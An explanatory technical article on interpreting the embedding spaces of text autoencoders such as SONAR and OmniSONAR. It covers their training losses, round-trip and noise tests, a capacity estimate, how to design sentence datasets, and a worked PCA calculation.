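# Interpreting the embedding spaces of text autoencoders

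## What a text autoencoder is and what its embeddings contain

A text autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns a sentence or short paragraph into a single embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the text from that embedding alone. The output is usually close to the input but not identical. Engineers have mostly built these models for translation and for matching sentences across languages. Researchers who study how neural networks store information began using them later, because all the information the decoder gets about the input is in the embedding.

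The best-known text autoencoder is Meta's SONAR (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023). It has one text encoder and one text decoder, each covering 200 languages.

### Vectors, distance and direction

An embedding is a vector, which is to say an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room. A SONAR embedding has 1,024 numbers, so it fixes a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, which nobody can picture but where the familiar formulas still work. The distance between two embeddings a and b is the length of the arrow from one to the other:

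‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀₂₄ − b₁₀₂₄)²)

A direction is a vector u of length 1. To measure how far an embedding z lies along u, we multiply each number in u by the matching number in z and add the results, which gives the dot product u · z. If u · z is high for texts about sport and low for all other texts, u may be a "sport direction". Much of the work on embeddings consists of looking for such directions.

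Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them and ignores their lengths. It equals (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Two points can therefore have a cosine similarity of 1 and still be some distance apart, as with (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are 5 apart. Both measures matter for SONAR because one of its training losses depends on distance, while the usual tests of its quality rank sentences by cosine similarity.

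### One sentence through SONAR

Duquenne and colleagues give a 36-word example sentence in which Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, cautions that some research is still in its early days. The tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a language token at the front to mark the text as English.

The tokens then go through the encoder, a transformer with 24 layers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. After the last layer there are n output vectors, h₁ to hₙ, one for each of the n tokens. Mean pooling averages them:

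z = (1/n) (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The result z is the embedding, which has 1,024 numbers regardless of the text's length. Averaging ignores the order of the token vectors, so the embedding preserves word order only if the encoder has already encoded it in the individual vectors. Duquenne and colleagues settled on the mean because taking the maximum of each coordinate gave worse results in early experiments, and using only the output at the end-of-sentence token made training unstable.

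The decoder also has 24 layers. It generates one token at a time, and a language token at the start of its output sets the language. In an ordinary translation model, the decoder can use all n encoder outputs at every step through cross-attention, but SONAR's decoder has only the embedding z. Given the embedding of an English text, it translates the text if the output language is set to French and tries to reproduce the original if it is set to English. Encoding a text, decoding its embedding and comparing the result with the original is called a round-trip test.

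The decoded version of Dr. Ur's sentence is close to the original. It keeps the person, university, city and medical association, and only three words differ: "chair" becomes "chairman", "cautioned" becomes "warned" and "days" becomes "stages". But this is a single example, chosen by its authors. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, gives another example in which an error changes the meaning. Its author ran two of the review's own paragraphs through SONAR and got nearly everything back, but the original mentioned embedding a text in French and decoding it in English, and the output swapped the two languages. The decoded paragraph reads fluently, so a quick reader would miss the error.

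### The training losses

What an embedding contains depends on what the training rewarded. Duquenne and colleagues did not start from nothing: they initialised both halves from NLLB 1B, Meta's translation model with about a billion parameters, and inserted the pooling step between encoder and decoder. They then trained on pairs of sentences that translate each other, for 100,000 updates, with a sum of three losses:

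L = L(translation) + 0.1 × L(distance) + 0.01 × L(denoising)

For the translation loss, the encoder embeds a sentence x as z(x), and the decoder has to produce its translation y. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, z(x)), which is small when the decoder gives high probability to each correct next token. The decoder's task is simpler if the French and German versions of a sentence have the same embedding, but Duquenne and colleagues point out that this loss alone doesn't guarantee that they will, because a deep decoder can learn to map two quite separate points to the same sentence.

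The distance loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between z(x) and z(y), the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, so minimizing it directly pulls the two embeddings together. Minimizing this loss alone can lead to collapse, a useless solution in which the encoder maps every text to the same point and the loss is zero. The decoding losses discourage collapse because a decoder cannot produce different sentences from identical vectors.

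The denoising loss trains the model to reconstruct a sentence in the original language from a corrupted copy. The sentence is corrupted so that the model doesn't just learn to copy its input.

After this, Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder, which fixes the embedding of every text for good, and trained the decoder alone for another 50,000 steps. They call the procedure random interpolation decoding. For each translation pair it picks a random point on the line between the two embeddings,

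z = λ z(x) + (1 − λ) z(y), with λ between 0 and 1,

and trains the decoder to write y from it. At λ = 1 the task is translation from x to y, at λ = 0 it is plain reconstruction of y, and in between it is a blend. So the decoder practises giving the same output all along the line from one language's embedding to the other's, which may be why the source language recorded in an embedding has little effect on the decoded text.

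### What faithful reconstruction costs

The weight of 0.01 on denoising looks oddly small for a model that people use as an autoencoder. A comparison by Duquenne and colleagues explains the choice. They used two measures on FLORES-200, a test set with the same sentences in about 200 languages.

The first measure is spBLEU, which scores an output from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of tokens it shares with a reference text. For reconstruction, the reference is the input. spBLEU compares wording, not meaning, so replacing "cautioned" with "warned" lowers the score.

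Cross-lingual search error measures how often a search over embeddings fails to match a sentence with its English translation. For each sentence, the search picks the English sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own, and any pick that is not the translation counts as an error. The basic version, xsim, has become too easy for good models. A harder version, xsim++, adds copies of the English sentences with a changed number, a swapped name or an altered causal claim. SONAR still makes errors on some of these. For example, given a Portuguese sentence saying that an infected person *may* infect 10 to 15 close contacts, it retrieved the English version saying that the person *will*.

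| Training | Same-language reconstruction (spBLEU) | Translation into English (spBLEU) | xsim error (%) | xsim++ error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation loss only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 19.6 |
| Translation + plain autoencoding | 94.6 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 65.7 |
| Translation + 0.1 × denoising | 41.6 | 31.6 | 2.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation + 0.1 × distance | 27.2 | 31.7 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| SONAR (all three), original decoder | 32.4 | 32.9 | 1.4 | 15.2 |
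| SONAR, fine-tuned decoder | 41.7 | 32.7 | 1.4 | 15.2 |

When training includes plain autoencoding, reconstruction is nearly perfect, averaging 94.6 across 200 languages, so a single vector can hold almost the exact wording of a sentence. But xsim++ error rises to 65.7%, and translation into English falls by almost half. Duquenne and colleagues suggest that because copying is much easier to learn than translating, the model gives each language its own representation instead of a shared one. The comparison is not perfectly matched, since the plain autoencoding run converged quickly and had only 50,000 steps, but that probably does not explain a 46-point gap in xsim++ error.

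SONAR is near the other end. Its designers gave up verbatim recall for a space in which a sentence and its translations lie close together. A decoded sentence may therefore lack a detail because training gave little reward for keeping it, rather than because the embedding's 1,024 numbers are too few to hold it.

The last two rows describe the same encoder, so the embeddings are identical, but reconstruction differs by 9.3 points. A round-trip score therefore measures the decoder as much as the embedding. The score can also overstate what the embedding contains. Duquenne and colleagues warn that a decoder is also a language model and can restore information that the vector lacks. For example, once it has written "Halifax, Nova", it can add "Scotia" because that word usually comes next in English, even if the vector doesn't encode it.

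Paraphrasing can lower a BLEU score even when the meaning is kept, so SONAR's score of 41.7 does not mean that it loses more than half of what a sentence says. When Duquenne and colleagues decoded embeddings of English speech into English text, SONAR scored 69.7 on BLEU, against 81.3 for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper v2. The scores were closer on BERTScore, at 0.951 and 0.972. BERTScore compares texts through a language model's vectors, so it penalises synonyms less. Duquenne and colleagues attribute the difference to SONAR's tendency to paraphrase. The same test gave only 25.7 BLEU for Swahili, so an average over many languages can hide large differences between them.

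### Neighbouring kinds of model

Most models called "text embedding models" have no decoder. They are encoders trained to give similar texts similar vectors, which people use to search, classify texts and retrieve documents for a chatbot. This training doesn't require a vector to hold enough information to rebuild the text, though it may still hold much of it. The forum review describes Vec2Text, a 2023 system by Morris and colleagues that learns to invert an encoder trained by others. It guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector and revises, for up to 50 rounds. On embeddings from an OpenAI retrieval model, it exactly recovered 60% of 32-token inputs and 8% of 128-token inputs. Text embedding models therefore differ from text autoencoders less in whether the information is present than in whether a decoder was trained with the encoder and can reconstruct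 text from its vectors in one pass.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes an existing vector, rather than text, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can train one on the embeddings of an already trained SONAR model.

Natural language autoencoders are newer than text autoencoders and easily confused with them because of the name. They start from a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it runs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe one model that turns an activation into a passage of English and another that turns the passage back into an activation. The more closely the two activations match, the better the passage scores. This reverses the order of a text autoencoder, which goes from text to vector to text. Lin and Chanin caution that the English can be confabulated,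 meaning plausible but wrong. SONAR's decoder can also write plausible falsehoods, but readers can compare a text autoencoder's output with the original text.

### From recurrent networks to OmniSONAR

Text autoencoders are older than the transformer. The 2015 models listed in *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary. The final summary can serve as the embedding. One of these models was trained on only about 10,000 sentences. LASER, which Artetxe and Schwenk published in 2019, had a recurrent encoder for 93 languages and learned from translation into English and Spanish only. Its decoder was there to help train the encoder, and it was deliberately shallow. A weak decoder has trouble producing the same sentence from two distant embeddings, so the encoder learns to place translations close together.

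Transformer versions followed. In 2021 Montero and colleagues put a learned bottleneck of 768 numbers on top of a frozen RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained it with a one-layer decoder on about 2.5 billion tokens. The next year a Google Brain group used 10 billion tokens and tried bottlenecks from 16 to 512 numbers. For SONAR, the review gives a maximum input of 512 tokens and estimates 100 billion training tokens by multiplying the number of updates by a batch size inferred from the NLLB paper. The review also compares three models on one short paragraph about embedding sizes. This is limited evidence, but SONAR did much better than the other two, reproducing the paragraph almost word for word. A bottleneck version of Google's T5 changed a dimension of 1,024 to "1025 pixels" and added a nonexistent model called TomatoBox. Vec2Text also did poorly, but it ran without any of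 its correction rounds.

*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniSONAR, a successor to SONAR whose encoder covers more than 4,200 language varieties as well as program code and mathematical expressions. Like SONAR, it turns a text into 1,024 numbers and gives the decoder nothing else, but most of its parts are different. The encoder and decoder both start from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model, instead of a translation model. The name of the source language is written in plain words before the text. The encoder takes the output at one special token and projects it down to 1,024 numbers, whereas SONAR averages the outputs across tokens.

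The largest change to the training is a contrastive loss where SONAR had the distance loss. For a sentence x with translation y it is roughly

−log [ eˢ⁽ˣ'ʸ⁾ / (eˢ⁽ˣ'ʸ⁾ + sum of eˢ⁽ˣ'ʸ′⁾ over wrong sentences y′) ],

where s is cosine similarity times a constant. The distance loss only pulls translations together, while this one also pushes everything else away. In a short test run the swap cut xsim++ error from 12.54% to 8.95%. The decoder earned its place in the same set of tests: the contrastive loss without a decoder gave 16.23%. In other words, having to write the sentence out again makes the encoder keep distinctions that matching alone lets slip. A later stage adds "hard negatives", near-miss sentences from another language model with, say, a negation inserted or a number changed.

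On the full FLORES-200 test, OmniSONAR has an xsim++ error of 6.1%, compared with 15.3% for SONAR. Translation into English improves less, from 52.9 to 55.4 on chrF++, a score of character and word overlap. It is less clear whether OmniSONAR is the better *autoencoder*, because its decoder is trained on translation throughout, without a denoising term like SONAR's, and outputs only English while the embedding space is being learned.

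Janeiro and colleagues report a BLEU of 99.71 for reconstructing 100 English documents that averaged 6,725 characters. Each sentence had its own embedding, and a much larger model, trained for the purpose, rebuilt each document from the full sequence. This is good evidence that a sequence of sentence embeddings loses little of the text, but it does not measure how well the standard decoder reconstructs text from a single vector.

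They also argue that SONAR's space is partly collapsed, because the numbers in its embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.0074, against 0.0356 for OmniSONAR. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the standard deviation may mostly reflect the length of each model's vectors. Two other models in the comparison have a standard deviation of 0.0312, which is 1/√1,024, the value for any 1,024 numbers that average zero and form a vector of length 1. By the same arithmetic, SONAR's vectors have a length of about 0.24. In a companion plot of how much the embeddings vary along each of their main directions, SONAR was also the only older model whose variation did not drop off early.

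OmniSONAR is a separately trained space with its own coordinates, so a direction found in SONAR means nothing there until someone finds it again.

### The language manifold, and why interpretability researchers use these models

A point made of 1,024 random numbers will almost certainly not be the embedding of any text, because embeddings of real text occupy a small part of the space. Many researchers picture that part as a manifold, a shape that looks flat from close up but may curve on a larger scale, like the surface of the Earth. "Language manifold" in this sense means that region, and it matters when someone edits a vector, because the edit can move the vector off the manifold to a place where the decoder was not trained. Some researchers instead use the phrase for how different languages are arranged within the space, such as whether English and French sentences form separate clusters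 or parallel copies of one shape. Janeiro and colleagues use "manifold" more loosely, for the embedding space itself.

A text autoencoder puts the information about a paragraph in one vector. In an ordinary language model, that information is spread over many tokens and layers, and a researcher has to guess where to look. The autoencoder's decoder also lets researchers test what a direction in the embedding space represents, which most embedding models don't allow. For example, to test whether a direction represents past tense, they can add it to the embedding of a present-tense sentence, decode the result, and see whether the tense changed and whether anything else did.

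A reader of the review asked in the comments whether any way of getting meaning out of these 1,024 numbers beats decoding them and reading the output. The review's author replied that they had found nothing general beyond variations on training a classifier to detect a property chosen in advance. The objection holds if the goal is to learn what a text says. Interpretability researchers want to know how the vector stores that content, and the decoded text is evidence about this but does not explain it.

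## Choosing sentences and testing how much text a vector holds

A study of an embedding space needs a question whose answer could be no, such as "Does negating a sentence always move its embedding in roughly the same direction?" This question also makes clear which sentences to collect. "How does SONAR represent grammar?" is too open-ended because it makes no claim that the data could contradict.

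### Building the sentence set

Natural sentences come first because they show how the property occurs in practice. People wrote them for their own reasons, in texts such as news reports, novels or regulations. The parallel translations in FLORES-200 suit questions about language. Famous texts are riskier, since the model may have seen them in training. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones faced this problem in *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), where they turned brain recordings of a person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories into sentence embeddings and decoded those into text. They wanted an embedding model and decoder whose training data they could check for the stories, but found none that also worked well enough.

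Properties of sentences are correlated in natural text. Negated sentences in a newspaper may be longer than the rest and more often about politics, so a direction that separates them from other sentences could represent length or politics instead of negation. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because the two sentences in each pair differ in only one property.

One such pair appears in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* by Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026). They took a 44-word sentence saying that funding for Fulbright grants "may be available" and inserted "not" after "may". The SONAR embeddings of the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Inserting "very well" instead, which hardly affects the meaning, gave a similarity of 0.96, so in this example the harmless edit moved the embedding further than the negation did. A sentence set therefore also needs control pairs, whose edits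 don't change the property being studied, to show how far any small edit moves a vector. The pairs should also vary in wording. If every negated sentence contains "not", the direction they share may represent that word rather than negation, so some pairs should use "never", "nobody" or "no longer".

Length needs particular care in SONAR. *SPARTA* (2025), a paper on fooling image-segmentation models with reworded prompts, found that across 790 texts, coordinate 654 of the embedding had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens. For 100 random coordinates, the correlation averaged only 0.20 in absolute value. The paper gives the embedding size as 768, though SONAR's is 1,024, so anyone who wants to use that coordinate should first confirm which coordinate tracks length. If the negated sentences are one token longer than their partners, a direction that separates the two groups may reflect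 length rather than negation. Length can also dominate a PCA plot. Adding a filler word to the shorter sentence keeps the lengths equal, as when "may not be available" is paired with "may soon be available".

To check for vocabulary cues, a researcher can train a classifier on word counts alone. If this bag-of-words baseline can tell the two groups apart, so can any embedding that records only which words occurred. For three tasks, *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (2021) swapped two parts of a sentence, so both versions contained the same words and the baseline scored at chance. On a fourth task, which altered grammatical agreement, the baseline scored slightly above chance because some word endings differed. InferSent, an older sentence encoder, did no better than the baseline on half of the tasks.

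Some of the sentences have to be held out until the end, because only a classifier's accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on is evidence that the vectors encode a property. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 1,025 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. A classifier trained on 300 negated and 300 plain sentences will therefore find a direction that separates them perfectly, and it would do so even if the labels were random.

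Both members of a pair belong on the same side of the split, and splitting by source is safer than splitting by sentence. Landau and colleagues held out whole recording sessions. Kersting and colleagues set their thresholds on ten randomly chosen years of the US Code of Federal Regulations and tested on the others. Much of the Code is reprinted from year to year, so the same sentence can end up on both sides, which weakens the test.

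### What 300 generated sentences can support

*Investigating Representations in the Embedding in SONAR Text Autoencoders* (2025), a capstone project from the ARENA AI safety programme, used about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations, all generated by a language model. The author acknowledges that the dataset was limited because the sentences were few, short and probably in one particular style.

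For some purposes, a small sample is less of a problem than an unrepresentative one. The author found that decoding an English embedding into English seemed to return the text word for word every time. If 300 sentences drawn at random all survive, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (three divided by the sample size gives the usual 95% limit). But that limit applies only to sentences like the ones in the sample. On the FLORES sentence about Dr. Ur, SONAR changed three of the 36 words. Testing another 3,000 sentences from the same generator would reduce the statistical error, but it would not make the result apply any better to news reports.

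Generated sentences may also be unusually easy to reconstruct. A language model tends to choose likely words, and so does SONAR's decoder, so the decoder will often choose the right word even where the vector is imprecise. The analysis also can't detect a property that never varies in the set. If all 300 sentences are short, cheerful statements, PCA will find no direction for questions, however strongly SONAR encodes them. The generator can also introduce unwanted variation. If it writes slightly more formal Spanish than English, formality becomes part of whatever direction separates the languages, and the two can't be distinguished using that set alone. A better design uses sentences from several sources and repeats the analysis on each, to show which directions appear in only one source.

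### Scoring a round trip

Before looking for concepts in the vectors, it makes sense to check that they contain the text by encoding sentences and decoding them back into the same language. There are several ways to score the output of this round-trip test.

Exact match is the share of outputs identical to their originals. It is unambiguous but harsh, since a changed comma counts as a failure.

BLEU gives partial credit. It computes p₁, the share of single words in the output that also occur in the original, and then p₂, p₃ and p₄, the same share for runs of two, three and four words. The score is

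BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the original, in which case it is less. For the sentence about Dr. Ur, the four shares are 33/36, 30/35, 27/34 and 24/33, which gives a BLEU of 82. (The spBLEU variant splits words into pieces, so its value would differ a little.) Now suppose that a decoder had returned the Fulbright sentence with "not" wrongly inserted. The shares would be 44/45, 42/44, 40/43 and 38/42, for a BLEU of 94. Three harmless synonyms cost 18 points, and an error that leaves the reader expecting the opposite costs 6.

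Measures of meaning only partly fix this problem. One option is to encode the output again and take its cosine similarity with the original embedding, but for the Fulbright pair that is 0.98. Another is BERTScore, which Landau and colleagues used to choose an embedding for their brain-decoding system. They compared SONAR with a T5-based model and with OpenAI's ADA embeddings, which need a separately trained decoder.

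| Embedding | Round trip (BERTScore) | Fit of score to noise (R²) | Correlation with length | Effective rank / dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SONAR | 0.981 | 0.902 | 0.819 | 197 / 1,024 |
| T5 | 0.813 | 0.333 | 0.569 | 183 / 768 |
| ADA | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.432 | 195 / 1,536 |

SONAR reconstructed text best by a wide margin, but Landau and colleagues chose ADA, largely because SONAR's leading principal components correlate so closely with sentence length (the length column gives the rank correlation). The duration of a brain recording reveals the length of the sentence, so a system predicting SONAR vectors could score well by learning little besides length.

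T5's round trip had a BERTScore of 0.813, but it may have recovered very little. The full system's output scored 0.830 with real brain recordings as input and 0.819 with noise in their place, so fluent English unrelated to the target already gets about 0.82. The comparison with T5 is loose because the noise control went through ADA. Anyone reporting BERTScore should work out this floor for their own data, which can be done simply by scoring each output against the wrong original.

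A second round trip helps check the decoded text. If the text is right, encoding it again should give nearly the same vector, and decoding that vector should give nearly the same text. Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, used this consistency to build what they describe as an accurate detector of faulty SONAR decodings. They also found that certain coordinates are sensitive to perturbation and can signal a bad decoding. The method doesn't need the original text, so it can be used on vectors that someone has edited. However, it can miss serious errors that barely change the vector, as with the inserted "not".

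No automatic score removes the need to read the outputs, especially the negations, numbers and names.

### Separating the vector's contribution from the decoder's

A perfect round trip doesn't prove that the vector held every word, because the decoder may supply some words from its own knowledge of language, as Duquenne and colleagues warn.

A test of how much a vector holds should use text that the decoder cannot guess from its knowledge of language. The ARENA project encoded strings of underscore tokens with a single word, such as "dog", somewhere among them. Knowledge of English would not help a decoder put "dog" fourth rather than ninth. SONAR reconstructed these strings correctly up to about 30 tokens, but in longer ones the word sometimes came back in the wrong place or disappeared. The embedding therefore records the position of a word, at least in short strings. But each string contains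 very little information, only one word and its position, so this result does not show that SONAR can store 30 arbitrary words.

Scrambled sentences are a harder test. Twelve different words can be arranged in 12! (about 479 million) orders, so storing the right one takes about 29 bits beyond the words themselves. A researcher can run each sentence through SONAR twice, once as written and once shuffled, and compare how many words come back and how many are in the right place. Recovering such improbable text is good evidence that the vector held it, but failure is only weak evidence that it didn't. The encoder was trained on real sentences, so it may represent a scrambled one badly, and the decoder tends to produce valid text even when the vector represents something else.

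Replacing a single predictable word avoids much of this trouble. For example, "Halifax, Nova Scotia" can be changed to "Halifax, Nova Lisbon" before encoding. If the decoder outputs "Lisbon", the word came from the vector, but if it outputs "Scotia", the decoder probably supplied the word itself.

### Adding noise

The round trip shows whether a vector can be decoded, but not how precisely the decoder needs it. To find out, one adds random noise to the embedding z and decodes the result:

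z′ = z + r ‖z‖ u,

where u is a random direction of length 1 and r is the length of the noise as a fraction of the vector's own length. Scaling by ‖z‖ matters because models differ in how long their vectors are. The test needs several values of r, several random draws at each, and the output at r = 0 for comparison.

Pochinkov, who wrote *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, tried this informally on SONAR and described the results in the comments. Decoding started to break when the noise exceeded about half the vector's length, or when the cosine similarity between z and z′ fell below about 0.9. He said he hadn't tested this deeply and that the results depended a lot on the text.

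These two thresholds are equivalent. In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so z and the noise form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. The length of z′ is then ‖z‖√(1 + r²), and its cosine similarity with z is 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.894 at r = 0.5. The agreement between the thresholds suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't a second piece of evidence.

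Noise half as long as the vector is two and a half times as long as the step that added "not" to the Fulbright sentence, since a cosine of 0.98 between two vectors of equal length corresponds to a distance of about 0.2 vector lengths. But the noise is spread over 1,024 perpendicular directions, so its typical size along any one of them, including the direction of that step, is 0.5/√1,024, or about 0.016 vector lengths. Random noise therefore almost never resembles a meaningful edit, and a model that tolerates a lot of it can still be sensitive to a short step in a direction that changes the meaning.

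Noise may also corrupt details at levels that leave most of the sentence intact. Kersting and colleagues added Gaussian noise of length about 0.032 to the embeddings of two sentences from a regulatory cost estimate, and repeated this ten times. They don't give the length of the vectors, so this noise can't be compared with Pochinkov's threshold. The wording mostly survived, and all ten outputs kept the central estimate of 29 million dollars, but none gave the correct range around it, 7.7 to 87 million. The range became 77 to 87 million, 7.7 to 8.7 million and, once, 7,700 to 8,700 dollars.

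Kersting and colleagues show no decoding without noise, so their outputs can't establish that noise destroys numbers first. Noise may not have been the main cause of the damaged numbers. Eight of the ten outputs changed the first sentence of the pair in exactly the same way, with "monetised" for "monetized" and "2023 to 2032" for "2023 through 2032". Random noise is unlikely to make the same changes eight times, so SONAR probably makes them without noise too, and it may also garble the range without noise.

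As noise increases, the decoded text stops making sense but remains grammatical. Kersting and colleagues also took the midpoint between the embeddings of two sentences, one about a well-planned journey and one about a badly planned journey, and moved it in a random direction by half the distance between them. The decoder produced a sentence in which preparation for "the pernicious intercontinental journey was not aware of any substantial obstacle arrangements". They count this as an intermediate meaning, but it reads more like fluent nonsense, so a noise test needs to score meaning as well as fluency.

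The noise column in the table from Landau and colleagues reports how well a fitted curve matches BERTScore as Gaussian noise increases. SONAR's R² of 0.902 means that its reconstructions worsen in a regular way, not that it tolerates noise well. A model whose reconstructions became very poor at the slightest noise could score just as high, provided the decline was smooth. T5's R² of 0.333 may simply reflect a BERTScore that started so low it had little room to fall.

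Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) ran a more systematic noise test on proto-tokens in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*. Proto-tokens are two input vectors, e and m, that an optimiser adjusts for each text, without an encoder, until a frozen language model (here Llama 3.2 1B) reproduces the text from them in a single pass. They stopped optimising once 90% of tokens were correct, or after 2,000 steps. They then added noise to e at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of its length, using Gaussian, uniform, exponential and sine-wave noise. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, and the curves for the four types had similar shapes, so the size of the noise seems to matter more than its distribution. They don't report a noise level at which reconstruction fails, and they added no noise to m, so the result can't be compared with Pochinkov's figure for SONAR.

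### A rough estimate of capacity

A reader of Pochinkov's review suggested using noise tolerance to count how many bits an embedding effectively holds. Information theory has a formula for this. A number with signal variance S that passes through Gaussian noise of variance N can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. If the noise is half as long as the vector, its squared length is a quarter of the vector's, so S/N = 4. Over 1,024 coordinates:

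1,024 × ½ × log₂(1 + 4) = 512 × log₂(5) ≈ 1,189 bits

At one bit per character, a common rough figure for English, that would be about 1,200 characters, or a long paragraph.

The calculation assumes that signal and noise are both spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions. This is true of the Gaussian noise by construction but doubtful for the signal, and any unevenness in the signal would lower the estimate. Landau and colleagues put SONAR's effective rank at 197, which means roughly that the embeddings vary as if they used 197 directions equally. If the signal is confined to 197 directions and the noise still covers all 1,024, the same formula gives about 440 bits. Results from Janeiro and colleagues suggest a higher estimate. Their plot shows no early drop in SONAR's variation and a steady decline in OmniSONAR's out to about 800 dimensions. If SONAR used 800 directions equally, the formula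 would give about 1,045 bits. Neither figure is conclusive, because the two studies used different measures and a narrow set of sentences lowers the effective rank.

The estimate also ignores the mean embedding. All SONAR embeddings may share a common component, which adds to every vector's length but carries no information about the text. If that component made up half of the squared length, S/N would drop to 2 and the capacity to about 810 bits.

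Even with the right assumptions, the result would be an upper limit on how much information a vector can carry with that much noise, and a vector without noise can carry more. The limit also doesn't predict how long a text SONAR can handle in practice. Pochinkov points to experiments in Meta's paper on the Large Concept Model, a language model that works on SONAR vectors, in which reconstruction seemed to degrade beyond about 250 characters. Those experiments measured only BLEU, so some of the decline may be due to paraphrasing.

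The amount of text a vector can hold also doesn't show how the space is organised. Bondarenko and colleagues tried to make each text's e vector resemble an ordinary sentence embedding of it. With a weak push, reconstruction mostly still worked but the similarity stayed near zero, while a strong push raised the similarity and made reconstruction much worse. A vector can evidently hold most of a text even when its position has little to do with the text's meaning, as measured by a standard embedding model. Requiring only that similar texts have similar e vectors worked better and kept reconstruction accurate. SONAR's training pulls translations together, so there is more reason to expect its space to be organised by meaning, but a good round-trip score is not evidence that it is.

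## Running PCA on sentence embeddings and reading the result

Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA) to see how an embedding space is organised. PCA finds the perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which a set of embeddings varies most, and ranks them by variance. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that finding the plane closest to the points is equivalent to finding the two-dimensional projection that keeps the most variance. The first two components span this plane.

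PCA uses no labels, so a component doesn't have to correspond to any concept. Calling the first component "formality" is an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

### The calculation

PCA can be done by hand if each embedding has only two numbers, as in the four embeddings (7, 4), (6, 5), (4, 1) and (3, 2).

1. Subtract the mean. The mean m is (5, 3), which leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).

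2. Form the covariance matrix C. To get the entry in row j and column k, multiply coordinates j and k of each centred vector, add up the products and divide by n − 1, where n is the number of vectors. Here both diagonal entries are 10/3 and both off-diagonal entries are 8/3.

3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector v is a direction that C stretches without turning, so Cv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. Here v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) with λ₁ = 6, and v₂ = (0.71, −0.71) with λ₂ = 0.67.

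4. Project. The score of embedding z on component k is vₖ · (z − m). On the first component, the four scores are 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12.

5. Report the share of variance, which is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The first component has 6/6.67, or 90%.

The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but a plot of it alone puts (7, 4) and (6, 5) in the same place, even though they are 1.41 apart, because they differ only along the second component.

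With SONAR, C has 1,024 rows and columns. In practice it is better not to form C at all and to take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred data instead, which gives the same directions. In Python, with one embedding per row of Z:

```
X = Z - Z.mean(axis=0)
U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
eigenvalues = s**2 / (len(X) - 1)
share = eigenvalues / eigenvalues.sum()
scores = X @ Vt.T
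```

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C are the squared singular values of the centered embedding matrix, divided by n − 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* recommends computing them this way partly to reduce rounding error. If two singular values differ by a factor of 10⁸, their eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, and computing them directly from C may round the smaller one to zero.

Some features of the output don't reflect the structure of the embedding space. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the same data can produce a mirror-image plot on another machine. Also, 600 centred vectors span at most 599 dimensions, so at least 425 of the 1,024 eigenvalues will be zero regardless of how SONAR uses its space.

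We can place held-out sentences on the plot by subtracting the original mean from their embeddings and projecting the results onto the original directions. Rerunning PCA with these sentences included would let them influence the axes they are used to test.

### Centring, scaling and normalising

Subtracting the mean matters because embeddings often share a large common component. Liu and Shu (2026) measured this component on Reddit comments with three encoders in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Two, mpnet and BGE, are sentence encoders trained to give similar texts similar vectors. The third, DeBERTa, is a general language model without that training, and they averaged its token vectors. They scaled every embedding to length 1.

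| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | First direction's share, uncentred | First component's share, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 92.5% | 32% |
| BGE | 0.520 | 52.5% | 3–4% |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 12.6% | 3–4% |

The first two columns nearly agree because, for vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the mean vector, and without centring the first direction points roughly at the mean. An uncentred analysis of BGE would therefore show one direction accounting for half of the total squared length, though that direction mostly reflects what all the comments have in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines claims that language models give very similar answers, centres its embeddings for the same reason.

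The analyst also chooses which mean to subtract. In a set of English and Spanish sentences, subtracting each language's own mean removes any constant offset between the languages, while subtracting one overall mean keeps that offset, so it can appear in the principal components.

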